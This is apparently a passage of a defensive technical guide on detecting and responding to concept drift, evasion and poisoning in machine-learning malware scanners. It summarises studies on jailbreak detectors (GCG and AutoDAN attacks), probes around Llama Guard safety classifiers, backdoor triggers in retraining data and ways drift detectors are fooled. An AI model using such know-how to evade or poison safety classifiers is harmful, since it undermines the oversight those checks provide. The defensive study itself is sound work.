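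The method needs correct family labels for every month, so it suits a review some months later better than a response to this week's alarm. It also can't show intent. The traits the oracle had learned for Dnotua were harmless in themselves. One was starting a background service, which 88% of Dnotua apps and 6% of benign apps did. Nothing in the data suggests that the people who wrote Dnotua were reacting to any particular classifier, and Chow and colleagues warn that a finding of this kind may reflect how the dataset was collected.

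### New features or new frequencies

After finding the slice and the class, the operator will want to know which features changed. Chen and colleagues tested whether previously unseen features matter. They distinguish feature-space drift, in which new files bring such features, from data-space drift, in which existing features become more or less common.

The study's main dataset had about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021. One classifier was retrained every month on data from the previous three months, always using the same 20,000 features, selected in early 2015. A second was retrained on the same schedule, but its 20,000 features were selected again each time. A third was never retrained, and its performance declined.

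The two retrained classifiers did almost equally well for seven years, and the one with old features was slightly ahead towards the end, even though the apps changed. The total number of distinct features seen grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and by the end of 2021 only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any app. Using less training data, more or fewer features, or another type of classifier made no notable difference. The result was the same for the Windows files in EMBER.

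The first place to look is the ranked list of familiar features whose shares have changed. A burst of unfamiliar strings is weak evidence of harm, because new software constantly produces them. But Chen and colleagues measured average performance over whole months, which a small campaign that depends on a new tool might not affect. They also assumed that correct labels were plentiful. Adding new features did improve the score when they tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself using its own verdicts as labels.

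### Check whether the change follows the model

If attackers are reacting to the scanner, their files should change after its model changes. But the scanner gets a new model every week, so any change in its data happens within seven days of a release, and a single change after a release is not evidence of an attack. Changes that repeatedly begin soon after releases are better evidence. If changes began on random days, the chance that six in a row would begin within two days of a release is (2/7)⁶, or about 1 in 1,800.

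The operator can also give a new model to half the customers a week before the other half. If malicious files change in the first half after the release, but in the second half only once it gets the model too, attackers are probably reacting to the model. This works only if attackers can't easily test against both halves, and it leaves half the customers with the older model for an extra week.

Legitimate developers and users also react to releases. When a new model wrongly blocks an installer, its publisher may rebuild it with a different packer, and users may upload the blocked file repeatedly. Timing can show that people are responding to the scanner, but not that they are attackers. The previous check, on which class moved, distinguishes attackers from legitimate developers and users.

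### Check for movement towards the boundary

Suppose the scanner flags files that score above 0.5, and successive variants of one malicious program score 0.95, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.48. We would expect this pattern if the program's author tests each version and keeps the changes that lower the score.

It isn't proof, however. Malware authors abandon programs that every product detects, so the average score of the surviving malware falls even if nobody alters a file. An author trying to evade other companies' products will often lower this scanner's scores too, without ever testing against it.

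If the deployed model's scores for the variants fall but those of a frozen model from three months ago stay near 0.9, a general change in malware is a less likely explanation. The malware's author may instead have targeted the deployed model specifically, or retraining may have taught that model to treat such files as benign. Scoring the program's old variants with both models distinguishes these two cases, because retraining would have lowered the old variants' scores too.

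Some detectors monitor a classifier's decision boundary without using labels. MD3, an earlier method by Sethi and Kantardzic, counts the items in the classifier's margin, the zone around the boundary where predictions are uncertain, and raises an alarm when the count changes sharply. In their 2018 tests, MD3 signalled drift only four times in streams with a total of 20 simulated attacks, because the attacks had landed well inside the region classified as legitimate. A rise in the count is useful, but attacks can evade the classifier without changing the count.

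### Inspect items and compare signatures

By now the operator has a slice, a class, a list of features and perhaps a date. An expert should look at a random selection of the items behind the change and some older ones from the same slice. It helps to ask whether an alteration has any purpose other than changing the verdict, and whether the items share an origin. Identical build times are one clue to a common origin, and they revealed the copies in Singh and colleagues' samples.

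| Cause | Typical signs | What else looks like this | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Malicious files lose the traits that the deployed model relies on, and alerts fall while an older model still flags the files | Malware authors change tools for their own reasons, or send less malware | Timing over several releases, and expert review of files that the model passes |
| Poisoning | A new model errs on a narrow group of files that the previous model handled well, and later verdicts contradict the group's training labels | Vendors' labels arrive late, or a model learns from its own mistakes | The route by which the files and labels entered the training set |
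| Flood of one campaign | Submissions jump, but the number of groups of near-copies hardly changes | A customer's software keeps resubmitting a file, or a researcher uploads a collection | The source and the first arrival date of each file |
| New legitimate software | Benign files change in many unrelated sources at once, and the change lasts | Malware imitates the new software or comes bundled with it | Digital signatures, and comparison with the publisher's own copy |
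| Pipeline fault | Malicious and benign files change together in every source, starting at the time of an update | A new compiler version alters most newly built programs | A rerun of the old and new software on stored files |

Several causes can operate in the same week, so the first explanation that fits may account for only part of the change. If a new installer accounts for 15,000 of the 19,500 additional packed files in the first example, the other 4,500 still need explaining. Some of them could be malware, since malware that imitates popular software would arrive at about the same time as the new installer.

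### Predict-Detect, a second model that attackers can't query

Because attackers can probe a deployed model, Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect framework keeps a second model whose answers nobody outside ever sees.

The operator ranks the features by how well each separates the two classes, then assigns them alternately to two groups so that both get some of the best ones. The prediction model is trained on one group and makes all the decisions. The detection model is trained on the other and stays hidden. The two usually agree on ordinary items. An attacker who has learned to satisfy the prediction model knows much less about the hidden model's features, so attack items tend to make the two models disagree.

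The system tracks the rate of disagreement D. For each new item, d is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree:

D(new) = (1 − 1/N) × D(old) + (1/N) × d

With N = 500, each new item has a weight of 1/500, and the weight of older items gradually shrinks. The operator estimates the normal value of D and its standard deviation from the training data, and the system suspects drift when D moves more than three standard deviations from normal. If D is normally 4% with a standard deviation of 1 point, a rise above 7% triggers the alarm. Experts then label the next N items. If accuracy on them has fallen significantly, the system retrains both models. Otherwise, it treats the alarm as false.

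Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four datasets: phishing pages, mouse movements of humans and bots, handwritten digits and artificial data. Each test had five rounds in which a simulated attacker probed the current model and then attacked it. On the phishing data, a model that was never retrained was right 50.7% of the time. Retraining with every label available immediately raised this to 95.7%. Predict-Detect reached 94.7% with labels for 5% of the items when it divided the features again after each attack, and 93.1% with labels for 6% when it kept the original division. Keeping the original division is safer in the long run, because a new division moves some hidden features into the model that attackers can probe.

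Across the experiments, the framework needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average. That percentage depends on how often attacks occur, because every alarm required 1,000 labels. The five-attack streams had 100,000 items. For the hypothetical scanner, 1,000 labels would take experts more than 12 days at 80 reviews a day, however many files arrived in the meantime.

Disagreement between models also helps to choose which items experts should label. In a test on artificial data with 5% malicious items, the experimenters could label only 25 items after an alarm. Of the labelled items, 4% were malicious when they chose at random, compared with 48% when they took up to half from the items on which the models disagreed. The second method also raised the F1 score for the whole stream from 0.66 to 0.84.

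The prediction model is less accurate because it uses only some of the features. With two groups, its accuracy on the phishing data was 92.1%, compared with 96.3% for a single model that used all of them. On a spam dataset with ten times as many features, accuracy was only 0.3 points lower.

The simulations did not test whether disagreement between the models can distinguish an attack from ordinary change. Sethi and Kantardzic drew all legitimate items from the same unchanging pool, so attackers caused all the drift. Attacks did produce disagreement, but ordinary change might too, since new legitimate software could well confuse one model more than the other. The simulated labels were also prompt and correct, and Sethi and Kantardzic leave attacks on retraining and labelling to future work. Attackers who know of a drift detector can sometimes avoid it, although Yang, Lie and Papernot found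 in August 2026 that larger changes can make attacks more visible.

### Detectors for poisoned streams

Poisoning is harder to diagnose than evasion, partly because a few hundred poisoned items can be enough and partly because ordinary errors have the same effect. With no attacker involved, DroidEvolver, which labels its own training data, scored an F1 of only 0.6 to 0.7 in Chen and colleagues' test, compared with more than 0.8 when it learned from correct labels. The damage began in the first month of testing.

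A drift detector can make poisoning worse. If false data triggers an alarm and the alarm triggers retraining, the system replaces a good model with one trained on that data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two forms of poisoning. In the first, the attacker adds individual corrupted items, which mostly interfere with learning from a real change. In the second, the false items resemble each other and form a believable new pattern, which can also set off a false alarm.

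Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each item's features and label and then tries to reconstruct them. When new items stop resembling old ones, the reconstruction gets worse. The detector works in four steps:

1. It averages the reconstruction error over each small batch of items.
2. It fits a trend line to the recent averages.
3. It tests whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one.
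4. If not, it signals drift.

Two additions protect the network from poisoned data. The first reduces the influence of items with extreme errors when the network learns from a batch. The second is a model of noise, which lets the network switch off an input that looks corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the new detector on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million items, including network intrusions and botnet traffic. They either changed 5% to 25% of the labels at random or inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 items each. Each detector triggered retraining of the same kind of classifier. Under both attacks, classifiers stayed more accurate with the new detector than with five existing ones. With the existing detectors, accuracy in many cases fell close to that of random guessing as the share of changed labels grew. The false patterns also did great damage, although they made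 up at most 2.5% of any stream. Much of that damage probably came from detectors responding to the patterns by discarding a good classifier.

These results show that the detector tolerates bad data, but not that it can recognise an attack. Korycki and Krawczyk measured the classifier's accuracy, not whether each alarm was right. Randomly changed labels resemble careless labelling more than an attacker's deliberate choices. The design also relies on attacks being occasional and small while real change persists and grows, but gradual poisoning persists and grows too. A detector that gives less weight to unusual items may also be slow to detect the first files of a real new campaign.

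Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, checked directly whether alarms coincided with poisoned items. They used network traffic from connected devices and five classifiers that learn continuously, and poisoned from 0% to 100% of the training data, changing labels in some runs and adding noise to the features in others. EDDM, which tracks the gaps between a classifier's errors, raised more alarms than the two other detectors they tried, but none of its alarms coincided with an item whose label they had changed. With added noise, they list six runs in which an alarm coincided with an altered item. Each of these runs had one such alarm, out of a total that ranged from 1 to 24.

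The reported count of zero alarms coinciding with poisoned items is doubtful. In some runs the researchers changed every training label, so any alarm on the training data would have coincided with a changed label. In the case with 24 alarms, they altered 40% of the items, so about ten alarms should have coincided with altered items by chance alone. The positions of the alarms and of the poisoned items probably don't refer to the same data.

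The number of alarms is better evidence. An adaptive random forest classifier set off 13 alarms with clean labels, 3 when 40% of the labels were wrong and 10 when all of them were. A Hoeffding tree set off 13 alarms both with clean labels and with 40% wrong. Its accuracy was 94.2% both times, and its other scores were exactly those of a model that gives every item the more common label. Such a model makes an error whenever an item with the rarer label arrives, so the alarms probably reflected the spacing of those items and not the poison.

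Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating detected drift as proof of poisoning. Their counts also suggest that labels may still be poisoned when an error-based detector raises no alarm. An operator who suspects poisoning will learn more from tracing where the doubtful labels came from and checking them against later verdicts than from the detector.

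## Respond to an alarm without training on the attack

The operator of the invented scanner trains a new model every week, so the files that set off an alarm will enter a training set within days, with whatever labels they have by then, unless the operator excludes them. The operator usually has to make that decision before anyone knows what caused the change.

### Choose a response

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
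|---|---|---|
| Wait | The change is small or has a known, harmless cause, or the labels are too young to judge | An attack continues in the meantime |
| Label a targeted sample | Nobody knows whether the files behind the change are malicious | It takes experts away from other reviews |
| Quarantine a source | The suspicious files come from a few sources or groups of near-copies | The next model learns nothing from real new malware among them |
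| Retrain | Malware or benign software has changed, and reviewers have confirmed the labels | The model learns from an attack that the reviewers missed |
| Roll back | The new model does worse than an earlier one on files with trusted labels | The earlier model misses recent malware |
| Change features | Malicious files match benign ones on every feature the model uses | It is slow, and attackers may imitate the new features too |

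Keeping last week's model for a few more days rarely does much harm, unless the alarm comes from malware that already gets past it. In the test by Saul and colleagues, a year without updates reduced a classifier's detection by only about two percentage points on average.

An operator can learn a lot in a day by having experts check a random sample of files from the suspicious group. If they check 60 files and all are malicious, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the group is malicious.

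The operator quarantines a source by keeping its files out of the training set while still scanning them and counting them in the statistics. Dropping them from the statistics too would hide what the source does next.

A bad batch stays in the scanner's training set for 12 weeks, which complicates rolling back. If the batch arrived a month ago, last week's model was trained on it too. The operator has to restore a model from before the batch arrived and remove the batch from the training set, or the next weekly retraining will bring the fault back.

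### Retrain on a schedule or on an alarm

In August 2026, Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared never retraining, retraining on every new batch of data, and retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm. The classifiers had to tell one family of Android malware from another, using samples from five families. With 20 ordered pairs of families and four types of classifier, they ran 80 experiments without retraining, 80 with regular retraining, and 240 with alarms from three detectors.

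For each pair, they sorted one family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, using the first 30 in each batch for training and the last 20 for testing. The table gives the average accuracy of a small neural network, which was the most accurate classifier under regular retraining. The last column is calculated from the share of retrainings that each detector avoided.

| When the operator retrains | Accuracy | Retrainings per 100 batches |
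|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 0 |
| Every batch | 96.7% | 100 |
| On an alarm from the one-class support vector machine | 94.9% | fewer than 35 |
| On an alarm from clustering | 94.8% | fewer than 42 |
| On an alarm from MMD | 93.8% | fewer than 31 |

The other classifiers showed the same gap. The best average accuracy without retraining was 84.2%, from a support vector machine. The worst with regular retraining was 93.3%, from XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that correct each other's errors.

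However, the gap is probably overstated. The researchers tuned each model's settings on the same test samples they used to score it, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They tuned a model retrained on every batch for each batch, but tuned a model that was never retrained only for the first. Half of every test also stayed the same, because the second family contributed the same 20 samples each time.

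The experiments also lacked a comparison with a slower retraining schedule. Retraining on every third batch would save about as much work as the one-class detector did. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the alarms came at good moments or whether fewer retrainings would have been enough regardless of timing. Every sample also had a correct label as soon as it arrived, so we can learn little from these experiments about an operator whose newest labels are the least reliable.

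### Let the model label its own data

Operators with no fresh labels can take a shortcut and let the current model label the new data, then train the next model on the result. The best evidence for this method comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (April 2025), which tested it on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For most of the jailbreaks, the researchers used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. To simulate ten attacks a day, they drew templates at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and added a different harmful request to each. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks from 76 templates. The other 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums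 and prompt-sharing sites, which they filtered and relabelled by hand.

They then fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data with correct labels. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period it missed about 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut that to 0.3%, as good as weekly retraining on correct labels.

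This can work when attacks change slowly. A slightly reworded jailbreak still gets a high score, so it enters the training set as a jailbreak, and the next model learns the new wording. This is easier in this dataset because each of the 76 templates appears about 39 times on average, so a detector that recognises a template once has many chances to use what it has learned.

The result also depended on a good start. When the first model had only one week of correctly labelled data, self-labelling worked much less well, especially with longer gaps between retrainings. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained:

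| Labels used in retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The detector's own labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-labelling was worse than doing nothing. The unchanged detector caught 98.0%, while the self-labelled ones caught 97.5%, 96.7% and 96.3%, in the same order. With a full month of initial data, on the other hand, monthly retraining did as well as weekly: both caught 99.7% in the last month of the dataset at a false positive rate of 0.1%. (The researchers ran these comparisons only once each, so differences of a point or less may be chance.)

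Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, in order to save work, also made detection worse. Using the most uncertain half of the data lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate from 99.8% to 97.8%. The detector's own labels are presumably wrong most often on uncertain prompts.

The method relies on attackers either not knowing about the detector or not writing jailbreaks to get past it, which isn't a safe assumption for a malware scanner. The detector also missed most attacks of a wholly new kind. The researchers generated 2,800 prompts with GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that automatically search for text that defeats a model's safety training. The self-labelled detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. If those prompts had arrived in the ordinary stream, the detector would have labelled about nine in ten of them benign, and its successor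 would have been trained on those labels.

For such cases, the researchers built a second tool that tests what a prompt does. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the tool separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the tool flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, with a false positive rate of 1% on benign prompts. That false positive rate makes the tool unsuitable for automatic labelling, but an expert could review the prompts it flags.

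### When the new data may be poisoned

Poisoned files are a problem even when every label is correct. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues consider an attacker who adds a trigger to benign files and leaves their labels alone. The model learns to associate the trigger with benign software, and the attacker later adds it to malware. A detector based on the model's errors may not raise an alarm, because the model still classifies the poisoned files correctly. A detector based on distances between distributions may register only ordinary drift and miss the few poisoned files in it. If that drift triggers retraining, the poisoned files go into the training set.

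Yudin and colleagues propose a test for telling poisoned files from merely unfamiliar ones. The operator adds increasing amounts of random noise to a file's features and records how much the model's malware score changes. Noise can break a trigger, so malware that depends on one should show the largest change. Files affected by ordinary drift should change less, and familiar files least. The researchers describe their results, on network traffic and Android malware, as preliminary. The test is useful for choosing files for expert review. It is less reliable for clearing them, because an attacker who knows about the test could look for a trigger that survives noise.

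### Retrain on selected examples

A smaller update built from well-chosen examples should give an attacker fewer chances to poison the model, as long as somebody checks those examples. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested selective updates for toxicity moderation, where a classifier detects abusive comments.

The system compares new comments with a reference set on five measures: the mix of character sequences, the amount of abuse aimed at identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the amount of toxicity it predicts, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. If any measure rises past its threshold, the system updates the classifier on 800 examples. Up to 35% are toxic comments that the classifier scored as harmless, 25% are missed abuse aimed at identity groups, 25% are harmless comments with high toxicity scores, and 15% are comments it was unsure about.

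On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the classifier was trained on comments from earlier years and tested on those from 2017. The distance between the overall text distributions was 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking an identity group had risen by 3.3 percentage points, which was enough to trigger an update. The second test used DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to be hard to classify.

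| Test | Update | Toxic comments caught | Toxic and missed, as a share of all comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | 800 random examples, balanced by label | 85.0% | 5.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | 800 selected examples | 87.8% | 6.1% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | 800 random examples, balanced by label | 81.7% | 7.9% | 58.6% |
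| DynaHate | 800 selected examples | 85.2% | 8.1% | 60.1% |

The figures for random examples are inconsistent. The misses in the other two Civil Comments rows imply that half of the test comments were toxic. If the toxic comments missed after random updating made up only 5.0% of all comments, then about 90% of toxic comments must have been caught, not 85.0%. The DynaHate rows have the same problem. Selected examples may have done better or worse than random ones, depending on which column is right.

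The updated classifiers did outperform the original, but some of that gain may come from the alert threshold. Xin and colleagues set the updated classifiers' thresholds on recent data, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments, while the original classifier kept a threshold set on older data. Resetting the original's threshold alone might have recovered much of the loss. On DynaHate, the figures imply that updating also raised the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged from about 63% to 71%.

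The selection relies on correct labels and favours examples whose label contradicts the classifier's score. Mislabelled examples have this property, so if an attacker can influence the labels, the selected data could contain more poison than random data. Experts would have to check all 800 selected examples, which takes ten days at the scanner's 80 reviews a day.

### Repair a layer around the classifier

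In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) avoid changing the classifier for as long as possible. Their safety classifiers judge whether a prompt and a chatbot's response are safe. The system adds two probes, one for items the classifier calls safe and one for items it calls unsafe. Each probe is a small logistic regression that reads the classifier's internal values and estimates how likely its verdict is to break the operator's written policy. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had passed.

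The probes also drive the alarms, because a rise in the number of verdicts that look wrong suggests drift. After an alarm:

1. The operator labels 300 items from the current traffic and refits the probes.
2. The operator tests the refitted probes on another 300 labelled items.
3. The update goes live if the system catches nearly as much unsafe content as before the drift and blocks little more harmless content, with a tolerance of five percentage points on each.
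4. Otherwise the operator labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times in all.
5. If every attempt fails, the operator fine-tunes the classifier.

Sandoval and Topcu ran this procedure on 100 simulated episodes. In each, they gradually introduced a category of harm new to the probes into the traffic of one classifier, Llama Guard 3. An update passed the test in 79 episodes, including 64 on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600.

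An update can pass the test without improving detection. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught a larger share of unsafe content than the old probes did, and the median improvement across all 79 was 1.4 percentage points. A detection rate measured on 300 items has a standard error of 3 to 7 points here, which is about the size of the tolerance, so some updates may have passed or failed by chance. The labels came from a language model that applied the policy, and the simulated campaigns didn't react to the system.

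They carried out the last step, fine-tuning, for one episode in which 3,720 labels had failed to help. Across five runs, the fine-tuned classifier caught an average of 6.3 percentage points more of the unsafe content, but in four of them it also blocked too much harmless content. After they refitted the probes to the new classifier, none of the five runs had this problem. An operator should therefore test a new model together with the thresholds and corrections it will be used with.

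### Retraining and resistance to attack

A retrained model may detect current malware and still be easy to evade. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026), retraining on all past data recovered only part of the accuracy that ageing models had lost on altered Android apps.

The researchers trained a simple stand-in model and altered the features that most influenced its classifications. They gave the altered feature values to seven other types of classifier. In models that were never retrained, changing four or five permissions and similar declared properties reversed about 20% of correct classifications. Changing counts of system calls, which record what an app does when it runs, reversed fewer than 1%.

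Without retraining, the loss of accuracy on altered apps grew with the gap between training and testing (rank correlations from 0.56 to 0.76). Retraining on all past data helped only partly. The researchers suggest this is because old apps make learning more stable but also dilute what the model learns from recent ones.

A scanner that retrains every week has much shorter gaps, so its loss from this cause may be small. The attack was also limited because it changed lists of feature values without producing working apps and never queried the target model. A malware author has to keep the program working but can test it against the scanner repeatedly. A second attack in the study failed completely, but only because most of its changes disappeared when the researchers rounded the features back to valid values, so its failure isn't evidence of the models' strength. Good detection of recent malware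 doesn't establish resistance to attack, so an operator needs to test the two separately.

### Checks before release

The most important check is a test set with trusted labels and arrival dates. At the invented scanner, experts review 80 randomly chosen files a day, which gives 6,720 labeled files in 12 weeks, about 336 of them malicious. These files and their near-copies must stay out of every training set. The dates let the operator see whether a new model does better on recent files by doing worse on older ones. The set should also include altered versions of current malware, and known malware from earlier years in case an attacker brings it back. If the operator keeps choosing models by their scores on the same files, those scores will gradually overstate how well the models perform, so the operator has to replace old files with new ones.

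Before training, the operator should limit how much any one source can contribute. A workable rule is to accept no more than twice a source's usual number of files, and no more than 200 files from any group of near-copies. New accounts have no usual number, so it makes sense to treat them all as one source. These limits make poisoning harder but can't prevent it, since Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents and an attacker could fit that many under most such limits.

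The operator then has experts review a sample of the latest week's files on which the new and previous models disagree. This review is needed because the trusted test set is too small to reveal a fault that affects a few hundred files a week. Files that only the previous model flags deserve the most attention, since successful poisoning would appear there.

Finally, the operator needs a rule for resetting the reference window. Sandoval and Topcu reset theirs after each accepted update by adding the new category of harm to the reference data at the rate it had reached when the alarm went off. They then started another campaign. They ran five such sequences, each of which ended after zero to four accepted updates. Two ended because a new campaign raised no alarm. By then the reference data contained several earlier campaigns, and the new one didn't change the monitored counts. Without an alarm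 nobody labelled anything, so there was no way to tell whether the new campaign did any harm. In the longest sequence, attack material made up more than half of the reference data.

Before a reset, the operator should explain the change and have experts confirm the labels. The operator should also leave confirmed attack files out of the new reference.

### A worked incident

On the Monday after week 40, the invented scanner's weekly statistics show 7,500 files built with a certain installer tool. The number is usually 3,000 and changes by about 300 from week to week, so the alarm is clear. The operator postpones the weekly retraining and keeps the model it trained after week 39.

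The current feature extractor still finds 3,000 such files in the reference week, which rules out a software change as the cause. Of the 4,500 extra files, 500 come from business customers and match a new version of an accounting package on its publisher's website. The other 4,000 come through the public upload form from 60 accounts, all less than a month old. These 4,000 files fall into three groups of near-copies, with 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 files.

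Vendors or the current model flagged only 700 of these 4,000 files. Under the scanner's labelling rule, the other 3,300 would have entered the training set as benign that day. The operator searches earlier weeks and finds 900 files from the first two groups that have already done so, then runs recent models on the 4,000 new files:

| Model trained after | Files from these groups labelled benign in its training set | New files it flags, out of 4,000 |
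|---|---|---|
| Week 36 | 0 | 3,400 |
| Week 37 | 200 | 2,600 |
| Week 38 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Week 39 (current) | 900 | 600 |

Each model does worse than the one before it, but other changes in the training data could have caused this. So on Tuesday the operator repeats the week 39 training without the 900 files. The resulting model flags 3,300 of the 4,000, so the mislabelled files caused most of the decline. The response is the same whether the attacker planned this or just kept sending malware that got through.

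Experts review 60 of the new files on Tuesday and 60 of the earlier 900 on Wednesday. All 120 are malicious. (The other 20 reviews each day continue to go to random files, so that the trusted test set doesn't stop growing.)

The operator considers rolling back to the week 36 model, which would catch 2,800 more of the new files. But on the trusted test set, that model catches only 289 of 336 malicious files, compared with 302 for the current model, so rolling back would miss about 1,900 more of the other malicious files each week. The operator instead keeps the current model and adds a temporary rule that blocks any file in the three groups of near-copies. The rule catches the whole campaign without the extra misses, at least until the attacker rewrites the program.

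On Thursday the operator trains a candidate model on data that excludes everything the 60 accounts sent, except for 200 files from each of the first two groups, which are labelled malicious. The operator keeps the third group out of training to test whether the model can recognise related files it hasn't seen.

The candidate does well on the trusted test set and on the third group. But when the operator runs both models on all of week 40's files, the candidate flags 1,900 files outside the campaign that the current model passes. Experts review 60 of them and find that 13 are copies of the accounting package. A full count shows that the candidate flags 410 of the 500 copies. It has learned to treat the installer tool itself as a sign of malware. The trusted test set was unlikely to reveal this, because a week's 560 random reviews would include a copy of the package only about a quarter of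 the time.

The operator adds confirmed benign files built with the same tool, including 200 copies of the package, to the training data and trains a second candidate on Friday. To check it fairly, the operator uses 3,000 older benign files built with the tool, none of which were used to train either candidate.

| Check | Current model | First candidate | Second candidate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
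| Malware caught, out of 336 trusted files | 302 | 305 | 304 | At least 299 |
| False alarms, out of 6,384 trusted benign files | 32 | 36 | 33 | At most 38 |
| Malware caught, out of 1,000 files in the third group | 150 | 890 | 870 | At least 850 |
| False alarms, out of 3,000 older files built with the tool | 15 | 240 | 21 | At most 30 |

The second candidate passes every check. The operator releases it to a tenth of the customers that evening and to the rest on Monday, after its weekend alert rate has stayed close to the rate predicted from the tests. The 60 accounts remain in quarantine.

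The operator also does not update the reference window yet. If the accounting package is still arriving in four weeks, the operator will raise the expected number of files built with the tool from 3,000 to 3,500. An automatic reset would have raised it to 7,500, and the next campaign of 4,000 files would then have looked like an ordinary week.
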